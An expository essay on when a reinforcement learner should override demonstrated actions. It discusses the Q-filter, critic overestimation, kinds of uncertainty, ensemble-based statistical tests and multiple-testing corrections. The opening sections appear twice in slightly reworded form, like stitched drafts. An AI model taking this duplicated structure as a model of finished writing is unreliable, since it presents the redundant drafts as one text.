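# When a Learner Should Depart from Demonstrated Actions: Criteria That Account for Uncertainty

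## What does it mean to depart from a demonstrated action?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In imitation learning, the program instead copies a demonstrator, which may be a person, an older controller or another program. Trial and error can take a very long time to find any reward, and an imitator rarely becomes much better than its demonstrator. Many systems therefore combine the two methods, starting with the demonstrator's actions and letting the learner substitute its own wherever they seem to bring more reward. Such a substitution is called a departure, or override. The learner compares actions using estimates based on limited data, which can be wrong. Researchers study how sure the learner should be before it departs, and what they can guarantee about the result.

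### A robot arm and a tower of blocks

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot arm to stack up to six blocks on a table. Their task illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is what the agent observes at a given moment, here the positions of the blocks. An *action* is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The agent picks an action fifty times a second and has five seconds, or 250 actions, to build a six-block tower. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. The agent receives a *reward* after each action, which in the version for tall towers is the number of blocks in place minus one.

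The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. They threw out more than half of their attempts because they had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block. The recordings they kept still include some dropped blocks, so a learner has reason to improve on the demonstrator as well as copy them.

The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ:

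R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Nair and colleagues set γ to 0.98, so a reward one second (fifty steps) away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives another interpretation, in which the agent plans as if the task had a 2% chance of ending at every step.

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The *advantage* of a is Q(s, a) minus the expected return from following the policy from s onwards, and it is positive if a is better than the policy's usual choice. The agent estimates Q-values with a neural network, the *critic*. Training moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just observed plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. A second network, the *actor*, represents the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that currently have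 higher estimated Q-values.

### Where a departure can happen

One way to depart from a demonstrated action is through the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, penalises the squared distance between the actor's output and the demonstrated action. Nair and colleagues add this penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning, and they point out that if it always applies, the learner cannot get far beyond the demonstrator. Departing here means dropping the penalty for a particular demonstration. This has no immediate effect outside training, and a later update can restore the penalty.

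A departure at action time has a more immediate effect, because the arm carries it out. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a policy cloned from demonstrations and the learner's own policy each propose an action at every step, and the system executes the one with the higher Q-value. This method needs a demonstrator, or a stand-in for one, that can propose an action in any state the learner reaches. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026) likewise distinguish experts that a learner can query from fixed sets of recordings. Their experts are mostly hand-tuned industrial controllers, which they treat as a baseline that the learner has to beat.

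*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) combines both mechanisms in one system for teams of robots. During training, a set of critics chooses for each robot between an imitated action and one from the robot's own policy, or actor. With that mechanism alone, the imitated actions succeeded and the critics scored them higher, but nothing moved the actors towards them, so the actors lagged behind the behaviour the team was showing. A learner can therefore follow its demonstrator at every step without learning to do what the demonstrator does. The researchers wanted robots that could work without the critics after training, so they added a penalty to the loss that pulls each actor towards the imitated action, more strongly the more the critics prefer it.

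The last place a departure can occur is in the final policy that an algorithm computes from records, such as hospital files, with no chance to try anything out. The recorded decisions came from some behaviour policy, and the new policy departs from it wherever it would choose differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a rule that keeps the behaviour policy's probability for every state-action pair that occurs fewer than a set number of times in the data. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a treatment policy decline to choose and hand the case to an expert or a trusted default. Mistakes here are the hardest to catch because no new evidence arrives until someone uses the policy.

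### The Q-filter

The basic rule for departing in the training loss is the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues. At each training step the algorithm draws a batch of demonstrated states sᵢ and actions aᵢ (128 of them in their experiments) and computes

L = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

The last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the learner imitates a demonstrated action only where the critic scores it above the action the learner would have taken.

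Suppose the critic scores the demonstrator's action at 2.10 and the learner's at 2.09. The penalty then applies in full. If the next update raises the learner's score to 2.11, the penalty disappears. A gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. Even when the filter applies the penalty, the actor is still trained to raise the critic's score, so it can settle between the two actions rather than copy the demonstrator.

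The Q-filter has no settled default when the evidence is unclear. In an exact tie, the learner keeps its own action because the inequality is strict, while in a near-tie, the critic's error can determine the outcome. At most, the formula guarantees that if the critic ranks the two actions correctly, the learner imitates a demonstrated action only when it is better than its own. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, object to both the single estimate and the yes-or-no decision based on it.

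A small change makes the rule favour the demonstrator. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) keeps the penalty on unless the learner's action scores better by more than a fraction ε of its own value. If the learner's action scores −20 and ε is 0.05, the margin is 1, so the learner still imitates a demonstrated action that scores −20.8. But the margin doesn't depend on how much data the critic was trained on for that action, so it doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

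A Q-value assumes some policy for the steps that follow, and in the Q-filter that policy is the learner's. For example, a demonstrator might swing a block high over the tower to start a placement that the learner cannot yet finish. The critic may correctly score that swing low because the learner would go on to drop the block, even though the demonstrator would have placed it. Work on learning from records often assumes instead that the existing policy continues after the action. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines the advantage of an action this way, as the gain over following the existing policy when that same policy carries on afterwards. An action can look like an improvement on one of these measures and a mistake on the other, so calling it "better than the demonstrator's action" means little without specifying which policy follows.

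### Why the learner's choice tends to look too good

Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose that several actions are equally good and that the critic misses each true value by a random amount between −1 and 1, with errors that average zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the highest of m such estimates exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the bias comes from choosing the highest. Because the critic learns from its own estimates, the inflated value then spreads to earlier states. In practice the errors differ from action to action, so they can change the ranking of actions, whereas raising every value by the same amount would leave the ranking intact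 and do no harm.

DDPG, the algorithm beneath the Q-filter, also overestimates the value of actions, even though it never searches through a list of them. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved under fairly simple assumptions that training an actor to maximise an imperfect critic's scores produces estimates that are too high, and they measured a clear overestimate in DDPG on two simulated walking tasks. They warn of a feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action and the actor then moves further towards it. This should bias the Q-filter's comparison towards the learner's action, because training has pushed that action towards high critic scores, errors included, while the demonstrator chose before the critic existed. When the learner's action scores only slightly higher than the demonstrator's, it will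 probably be the worse of the two fairly often.

### Not knowing, as opposed to chance

How far a learner should trust a Q-value depends on the kind of uncertainty around it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Nobody can learn to predict how a fair coin will land. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

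Suppose that releasing a block from a certain height topples the tower one time in ten. The Q-value already includes this randomness because it is an average over outcomes. Now suppose that the arm has tried the release only three times and the tower stood each time. The critic's score may be high, but three trials are little evidence for it. A rule for departing from demonstrated actions needs to measure this second kind of uncertainty, which comes from having too few trials. In practice the two kinds are linked, because the more random the outcomes are, the more trials it takes to estimate their average.

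According to *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also include the possibility that the whole type of model is wrong, a problem that more data of the same sort will not fix.

There is a reasonable argument that the source of a learner's uncertainty should not matter, because under Bayesian decision theory, an agent that must choose now should take the option with the higher expected value. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source might be irrelevant to a forced choice, but reply that an agent can often refuse, wait or gather more data first. A learner with a demonstrator usually has such an alternative, because it can fall back on the demonstrated action. That reply seems to me incomplete on its own, since falling back is also a choice with an expected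 value.

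## What does it mean to depart from a demonstrated action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In imitation learning, the program instead copies a demonstrator, which may be a person, an older controller or another program. Trial and error can take a very long time to find any reward, and an imitator rarely performs much better than its demonstrator, so many systems combine the two methods. They start with the demonstrator's actions and let the learner substitute its own wherever these seem to bring more reward. Such a substitution is called a departure, or override. The learner compares actions using estimates built from limited data, and those estimates can be wrong. Researchers therefore study how sure the learner should be before it departs, and what can be guaranteed about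 the result.

### A robot arm and a tower of blocks

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, taught a simulated robot arm to stack up to six blocks on a table. Their task illustrates the basic terms. The *state* is what the agent observes at each moment, here the positions of the blocks. An *action* is four numbers, three for where the gripper should go and one for how far apart its fingers should be. The agent picks a new action fifty times a second, so it has 250 actions in the five seconds allowed for a six-block tower. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that turns a state into an action. The agent receives a *reward* after each action. In the version of the task for tall towers, the reward is the number of blocks in place minus one.

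The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. They threw out more than half of their attempts because they had knocked the tower over while letting go of a block, and the recordings they kept still include some dropped blocks. These demonstrations are worth copying, but they also leave room for a learner to improve on them.

The agent's aim is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ:

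R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Nair and colleagues set γ to 0.98, so a reward one second (fifty steps) away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. In another interpretation, from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent plans as if the task had a 2% chance of ending at every step.

The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The *advantage* of a is Q(s, a) minus the expected return from following the policy from s onwards, so it is positive if a is better than the policy's usual choice. The agent doesn't know these values, so it trains a neural network, the *critic*, to estimate them. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards the observed reward plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next state. A second network, the *actor*, represents the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with higher Q-values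 under the current critic.

### Where a departure can happen

One place a learner can depart from a demonstration is the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, penalises the squared distance between the actor's output and the demonstrated action. Nair and colleagues add this penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning and point out that the learner cannot become much better than the demonstrator if the penalty always applies. To depart here means dropping the penalty for a particular demonstration. Training then stops pulling the actor towards that recorded action, but nothing happens in the world at that moment, and a later update can restore the penalty.

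A departure at action time is more immediate, because the arm moves. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an imitation policy and the learner's own policy each propose an action at every step, and the system executes the one with the higher Q-value. This comparison requires a demonstrator, or a stand-in for one, that can propose an action in any state the learner reaches. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) distinguishes experts that a learner can query from fixed sets of recordings. Its experts are conventional controllers, such as one that regulates a glass furnace, and the paper treats the expert's performance as a minimum that the learner has to beat.

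*Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) uses both mechanisms to train teams of robots, because a learner can follow its demonstrator at every step without learning to do what the demonstrator does. During training, a set of critics chooses for each robot between an imitated action and the robot's own. With this selection alone, successful imitated actions earned higher scores, but nothing moved the actors towards them, so the robots' own policies lagged behind the team's actual behaviour. The researchers wanted the robots to work without the critics after training, so they added a penalty to the loss that pulls each actor towards the imitated action, more strongly the more the critics' scores favour it.

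The last place a departure can occur is in the final policy that an algorithm computes from existing records, such as hospital files, without being able to try anything out. The recorded decisions came from some behaviour policy, and the new policy departs from it wherever it would choose differently. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) describes a rule that keeps the behaviour policy's probability for any state-action pair that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) let a treatment policy abstain and defer to an expert or a trusted default. Mistakes here are the hardest to catch because no new evidence arrives until someone uses the policy.

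### The Q-filter

The basic rule for departing in the training loss is the Q-filter of Nair and colleagues. At each training step the algorithm draws a batch of demonstrated states sᵢ and actions aᵢ (128 of them in their experiments) and computes

L = Σᵢ ‖π(sᵢ) − aᵢ‖² · 1[ Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) > Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ]

The last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so the learner imitates a demonstrated action only where the critic scores it above the action the learner would have taken.

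Suppose the critic scores the demonstrator's action 2.10 and the learner's 2.09. The penalty applies in full. If the next update raises the learner's score to 2.11, the penalty disappears. A gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 10. Even when the penalty applies, the actor is still trained towards high critic scores, so it can settle somewhere between the two actions.

The Q-filter has no settled default when the evidence is unclear. If the critic's estimates for the two actions tie exactly, the learner does not imitate the demonstration, because the inequality is strict. If they nearly tie, the outcome depends on which action the critic's error favours. At most, the formula guarantees that if the critic ranks the two actions correctly, the learner imitates only demonstrated actions that are better than its own. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy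 Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, object both to relying on a single estimate and to basing a yes-or-no decision on it.

A small change makes the rule favour the demonstrator. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) keeps the penalty unless the learner's action scores better by at least a fraction ε of its own value. If the learner's action scores −20 and ε is 0.05, the margin is 1, so the learner goes on imitating a demonstrated action that scores −20.8. But the margin doesn't account for uncertainty in the critic's scores, because it is the same whether the critic has trained on the action ten thousand times or never.

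A Q-value assumes some policy for the steps that follow, and in the Q-filter that policy is the learner's. For example, the demonstrator might swing a block high over the tower to start a placement that the learner cannot yet finish. The critic may correctly score that swing low because the learner would go on to drop the block, even though the demonstrator would have placed it. Work on learning from records can use the existing policy instead. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) defines the advantage of an action as the gain over following the existing policy, assuming that the same policy carries on afterwards. An action can look like an improvement on one of these measures and a mistake on the other, so a claim that an action is better than the demonstrator's needs to specify which policy is followed afterwards.

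### Why the learner's choice tends to look too good

Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose several actions are equally good and the critic misses each true value by a random amount between −1 and 1, so that its errors average zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the highest of m such estimates exceeds the true value by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten. Because the critic learns from its own estimates, this bias then spreads to earlier states. The policy need be no worse if every value rises by the same amount, since the ranking of actions stays the same, but in practice the errors differ from action to action.

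DDPG, the algorithm beneath the Q-filter, also overestimates the value of actions, even though it never searches through a list of them. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves, under some basic assumptions, that training an actor to raise an imperfect critic's scores produces estimates that are too high. It also reports a clear overestimate in DDPG on two simulated walking and hopping tasks, and describes a possible feedback loop in which the critic overrates a poor action and the actor then moves further towards it. This should bias the Q-filter's comparison in favour of the learner's action, because training has pushed that action towards high critic scores, errors included, while the demonstrator chose before the critic existed. A learner's action that scores only slightly higher should therefore, fairly often, be the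 worse of the two.

### Ignorance and chance

How much to trust a Q-value depends on the kind of uncertainty around it. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. A person who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about how a fair coin will land. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study will help them predict the coin toss.

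Suppose that releasing a block from a certain height topples the tower one time in ten. The Q-value already accounts for this chance because it is an average over outcomes. Now suppose that the arm has tried the release only three times and the tower stood each time. The critic's score may be high, but three trials are little evidence for it. A rule for departing needs to measure this uncertainty about the average. Chance affects this uncertainty too, since the more random the outcomes are, the more trials it takes to estimate their average.

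According to *Machine Learning* (2025), researchers in the field usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also include the possibility that the type of model is wrong, a problem that more data of the same kind will not fix.

If an agent has to choose now, then under Bayesian decision theory it should take the option with the higher expected value, whatever the source of its uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source might be irrelevant to a forced choice, but answer that an agent can often refuse, wait or gather more data first. A learner with a demonstrator can usually fall back on the demonstrated action. But falling back is also a choice with an expected value, so having that option is not enough to show that the source of uncertainty matters. The case also depends on the stakes and on overestimation,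 which means that the values being compared are not accurate expected values.

### What a mistake costs

Let p be the probability that a departure is an improvement, G the gain if it is, and L the loss if it is not. Departing is better on average when pG > (1 − p)L, that is, when p > L / (G + L). If G and L are equal, p only has to exceed one half, which is roughly the standard that a point-estimate filter applies. If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to exceed 90%. In a simulator, where a toppled tower wastes a few seconds of computing, a threshold below one half may be reasonable.

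A defender of the plain filter can reply that the reward should account for such losses. In the tower task, the arm earns 4 per step with five blocks in place. A sixth block would raise this to 5, while a collapse down to the bottom block would cut it to 0. Trying to add the sixth block is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds more than about 80% of the time, and an accurate Q-value already accounts for this tradeoff. Nair and colleagues observed this effect when they removed the cloning penalty: their agent learned to stop partway up because going higher could bring down what it had built. Departing from the demonstration was the more cautious choice there, so following the demonstrator is not always safer.

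But the reply assumes that the Q-value is accurate, which is in doubt, and it covers only the harms that the designer included in the reward. Some harms are hard to include. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) starts from the medical principle of doing no harm, under which causing the death of a patient who would have lived untreated is worse than failing to save one who would have died. A reward that depends only on the outcome cannot express this difference, because it assigns the same value to a treated patient's death in both cases.

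Suppose that, of every 100 patients given a drug, it saves 15 and kills 5 who would otherwise have lived. Ten more patients survive overall, so a policy chosen to maximize survival would give the drug to everyone. But if each death the drug causes counts four times as much as a death it prevents, the net benefit is 15 − 20 = −5. A trial shows only the net gain of ten survivors, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. A drug that saved ten and killed none would produce the same data. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to a comparison policy.

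That comparison is unavoidable because, as *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) argues, harm exists only relative to a reference such as the status quo. For a learner with a demonstrator, the demonstrator's behaviour is an obvious reference, but the choice of reference can affect which rule the learner adopts. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure, the resulting rules changed substantially with the weight on harm and with the comparison policy.

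## Which test shows that departing is better?

How likely an improvement has to be depends on the stakes, but the learner also needs to estimate how likely it is. The usual approach is to train several critics on the same task and treat their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Different ways of turning the same critic scores into a decision can give opposite answers.

### Five tests

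Let ℓ be the value of the learner's action in some state and d the value of the demonstrator's. Each critic supplies one estimate of ℓ and one of d. Write mean( ) and sd( ) for the average and standard deviation across critics, k for a number of standard deviations that the designer picks, and α for the chance of a mistake that the designer will accept. The learner could depart when:

- its action has the higher mean: mean(ℓ) > mean(d)
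- its lower bound exceeds the demonstrator's mean: mean(ℓ) − k·sd(ℓ) > mean(d)
- its lower bound exceeds the demonstrator's upper bound: mean(ℓ) − k·sd(ℓ) > mean(d) + k·sd(d)
- the lower bound on the difference is above zero: mean(ℓ − d) − k·sd(ℓ − d) > 0
- the probability of improvement is high enough: P(ℓ > d given the data) > 1 − α

The last two tests are closely related. If the learner's uncertainty about ℓ − d is normally distributed, the probability of improvement is Φ(mean(ℓ − d) / sd(ℓ − d)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Requiring a probability of 95% is then the same as setting k to about 1.64 in the test on the difference, and k = 1 corresponds to about 84%.

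Suppose five critics score the demonstrator's action at 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.59, and the learner's at 0.90, 0.40, 0.85, 0.35 and 0.75. The means are 0.60 and 0.65, so a comparison of means favours departing. But the learner's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.26, which puts its lower bound at 0.39 when k is 1, well below the demonstrator's mean of 0.60. *GEM* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate actions in offline learning, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of critics instead of by one fewer, which would raise the bound only to 0.42.

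Subtracting the scores critic by critic gives 0.30, −0.22, 0.27, −0.26 and 0.16, so the learner scores higher under only three of the five critics. The differences have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so their lower bound is −0.22. Under the normal approximation, the probability of improvement is about 57%. That would be enough to justify departing if the possible gain and loss were equal and the scores were trustworthy, but it is far below 95%.

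### Why the difference matters

If the learner's five scores stay the same but the demonstrator's change to 0.85, 0.35, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.70, the means are still 0.65 and 0.60, but every critic scores the learner's action exactly 0.05 higher than the demonstrator's. This might happen if the learner releases a block slightly more gently than the demonstrator, while the critics disagree about whether the arm can finish the tower afterwards. That disagreement raises or lowers both scores together and has little to do with which release is better.

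With k = 1 and a required probability of 95%, the tests give these results:

| Test | Critics disagree mainly about the learner's action | Critics disagree about both actions together |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean | 0.65 > 0.60, depart | 0.65 > 0.60, depart |
| Lower bound against mean | 0.39 < 0.60, stay | 0.39 < 0.60, stay |
| Lower bound against upper bound | 0.39 < 0.62, stay | 0.39 < 0.86, stay |
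| Lower bound on the difference | −0.22 < 0, stay | 0.05 > 0, depart |
| Probability of improvement | 57%, stay | 100%, depart |

The results differ because of correlation, which enters the variance of the difference:

sd(ℓ − d)² = sd(ℓ)² + sd(d)² − 2r·sd(ℓ)·sd(d)

Here r is the correlation between the critics' scores for the two actions. When every critic reports the same gap, r is 1, the two standard deviations are equal, and the right-hand side is zero. Zhu and colleagues leave out the correlation term when they calculate how likely the demonstrated action is to be better. On these scores, their formula would give the learner's action only a 55% chance of being better, although all five critics agree that it is. A negative correlation would make the same formula overconfident.

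The 100% in the table shouldn't be taken literally, because five critics trained on the same data can share a mistake. This is especially likely if they all train towards identical targets, which *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) found to be the most common practice.

Pfister and Janczyk (2013), in *Confidence intervals for two sample means*, illustrate these two kinds of comparison with invented ratings of how much people like an experimenter with and without a dose of pheromones. The five ratings are 7, 3, 4, 2 and 5 without pheromones and 8, 5, 6, 5 and 7 with them. If ten different people gave these ratings, the average difference of 2.0 has a margin of error of 2.40 and is not significant. If the same five people gave both sets, the margin is 0.88 and the difference is significant. Critics resemble the five people who gave both sets, because each critic scores both actions.

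Their margins use the standard error, however, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. Using the standard error would be a mistake with critics. Suppose a designer trained 100 critics and their differences still had a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard error would be 0.027, and a one-sided 95% lower bound would be just above zero. The learner would then depart, although the arm had gathered no new experience. Unlike extra people in a study, extra critics add no new evidence, because they are trained on the same data. The standard deviation is the better choice because it does not shrink just because there are more critics.

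The same issue arises when comparing whole policies. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, construct a case in which the outcome depends on one unknown feature of the environment. The learner's policy earns 11 if this feature is favourable and −9 if it is not, while the existing policy earns 10 or −10, so the learner's policy is better by 1 in both cases. But a test that compares the learner's worst case (−9) with the existing policy's best case (10) keeps the existing policy. The existing policy would fail the same test against itself, because its worst case (−10) is below its best case (10).

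Comparing separate bounds is always at least as strict as bounding the difference with the same k, because sd(ℓ − d) never exceeds sd(ℓ) + sd(d). If the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, separate bounds require a gap about 41% larger. Comparing the learner's lower bound with the demonstrator's mean ignores uncertainty about the demonstrator, so it can approve a departure that the test on the difference would reject. If the critics agree exactly on the demonstrator's value, all three tests give the same answer.

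Testing the difference takes only a subtraction with a critic ensemble, but it is much harder for whole policies in an uncertain environment. Petrik and colleagues proved that finding the policy with the best worst-case improvement is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to solve every case. Their practical method assumes that the model is exact for the existing policy's actions, which is reasonable when that policy generated most of the data.

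### The default action

Failing one of these tests doesn't show that the demonstrator's action is better. With the first set of scores, the learner also has no good evidence for staying with that action. It still has to act, and the action it takes when the evidence is inconclusive is the default action. A designer can make the demonstrator's action the default by putting the burden of proof on the learner. *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues, 2020) does this with a hypothesis test.

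The choice of default is separate from the measurement of uncertainty. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for policies that decide who receives a treatment. Hidden factors, such as a worker's motivation, affect both who enrols in job training and how much they earn later, so the benefit of treatment is known only as a range of possible values. The paper derives the best decision under two criteria. Both can be applied to the first set of critics by treating one standard deviation either side of the mean, −0.22 to 0.32, as the range of possible gains from departing.

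One criterion is to choose the option with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. Departing could lose 0.22, while staying has an improvement of zero, so the learner stays. Under this criterion, the learner keeps to the baseline whenever the range of possible improvements from departing includes zero.

The other criterion is minimax regret, which minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. Departing could cost 0.22, but staying could forgo a gain of 0.32. The best policy is to depart at random with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.22), or about 59%, which limits the expected shortfall to 0.13 in either case. If the learner cannot randomise, it should depart, because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Both criteria use the same range and are cautious in some sense, but only the first favours the demonstrator.

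A policy can end up choosing the default for most people. Jin and colleagues also applied a version of their method to a US job-training study, with a third option of letting applicants decide for themselves. When they assumed no hidden factors, the policy assigned 93.5% of applicants to training and the other 6.5% to no training. When they allowed hidden factors to change the odds of enrolling by up to a factor of 1.5, it let 98.5% of applicants decide for themselves.

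Pessimism alone does not make the demonstrator's action the default either. Suppose a learner picks whichever action has the higher lower bound. It has tried its own action thousands of times, and the critics' estimates of that action's value average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The demonstrator's action appears in only a few recordings, and its estimates average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The lower bounds, one standard deviation below the mean, are 0.54 and 0.40, so the learner departs even though its own action has the lower mean. This rule favours the more familiar action, which is usually the demonstrator's in a dataset the demonstrator produced, but may be the learner's own if it has few demonstrations and a lot of its own experience.

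Pessimism favours the demonstrator only if it applies to the improvement over the demonstrator. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this relative pessimism, and argues that a learner with no information about rewards should copy the behaviour policy exactly, since any other policy does worse under some possible set of rewards. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues propose two imitation weights, one of which tends towards one half as uncertainty grows and the other towards zero, so neither leads to full imitation when the learner is most unsure.

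A learner that must never do worse on average than the demonstrator can still sometimes depart from the demonstrated actions. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two alternatives to the existing policy. An unknown fact determines which alternative gains 1 and which gains nothing. Neither alternative alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss gains one half on average in either case.

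### Testing many states and actions

So far the learner has made only one comparison, but in practice it makes many. Suppose the learner's action is no better than the demonstrator's in 20 states, and it tests each state separately with a 5% chance of wrongly departing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong departure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each test then has an error rate of 0.25%, which raises k from about 1.64 to 2.81 under a normal approximation. This keeps the chance of any wrong departure to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

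A similar problem arises within a single state, where picking the highest of several scores leads to overestimation. *GEM* subtracts a multiple of the critics' disagreement to reduce this overestimation, but a fixed multiple does not eliminate it, because with enough candidates some will pass by chance.

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, study this for rules that treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. They warn that calculating an ordinary lower bound for every cutoff and then adopting one whose bound is above zero pushes the error rate far above its stated level. A common solution is to choose a candidate on one part of the data and test it on the rest. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) reserves data for a single test of one candidate and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

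With this solution, the data used for choosing a candidate cannot also be used for testing it, and in noisy data the one chosen candidate often fails. Cho and colleagues therefore test several candidates together, with bounds that account for the correlations between them. Sawarni and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction instead. In simulations with five candidate policies, they tested each at the 1% level, and their method adopted a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 or fewer records, though, testing a single candidate worked better. *SNPL* (2025) is designed to avoid both data splitting and multiple-testing corrections by learning a policy and evaluating it at the same time.

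Some guarantees cover every state and action at once. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an uncertainty measure as valid only if, with a stated probability, it bounds the error of a one-step value update for all state-action pairs simultaneously. Petrik and colleagues give a formula for a similar bound on a model's predictions of the next state, where N is the number of times the data include a given state and action:

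error ≤ √( (2/N) · log(states × actions × 2^states / δ) )

The bound holds for all state-action pairs at once with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, keeping the error below 0.5 takes 627 observations of each pair. A bound for one pair would take 579, so covering all 400 adds only about 8%. Most of the observations are needed to estimate the probabilities of 100 possible next states. But the formula requires a finite list of states and actions, which a robot arm with continuous positions does not have.

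### Error rates and probabilities

A 5% error rate and a 95% probability of improvement measure different things. The guarantee in Cho and colleagues is frequentist, so it treats the policies' values as fixed and the data as random. If researchers repeated the whole procedure on new datasets, it would choose a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of them, provided the datasets were large. A Bayesian posterior probability is the probability that this particular departure is an improvement, given the learner's one dataset and a prior, which describes what was plausible before seeing the data.

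A test's error rate can be much lower than the share of approved departures that are mistakes. Suppose the learner's action is better in 100 of 1,000 states and very slightly worse in the other 900. A test with a 5% error rate wrongly approves about 45 departures. If it also detects half of the real improvements, it approves 50 good ones, so nearly half of all approved departures are mistakes. If the learner instead departed only when the posterior probability that its action is better was above 95%, and its prior was correct, fewer than 5% of departures would be mistakes on average. Even then, 1,000 departures could include dozens of mistakes.

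Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian probabilities need correcting for multiple tests. Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that they don't, because a joint prior already accounts for the multiple tests. If the prior links the effects in two groups, weak results in one make a striking result in the other less believable. For a robot, failed releases at one height would lower the estimated value of a release slightly higher up. This argument depends on having a suitable prior. The average of an ensemble's scores doesn't necessarily come from one, so selection may still distort the ensemble's probabilities.

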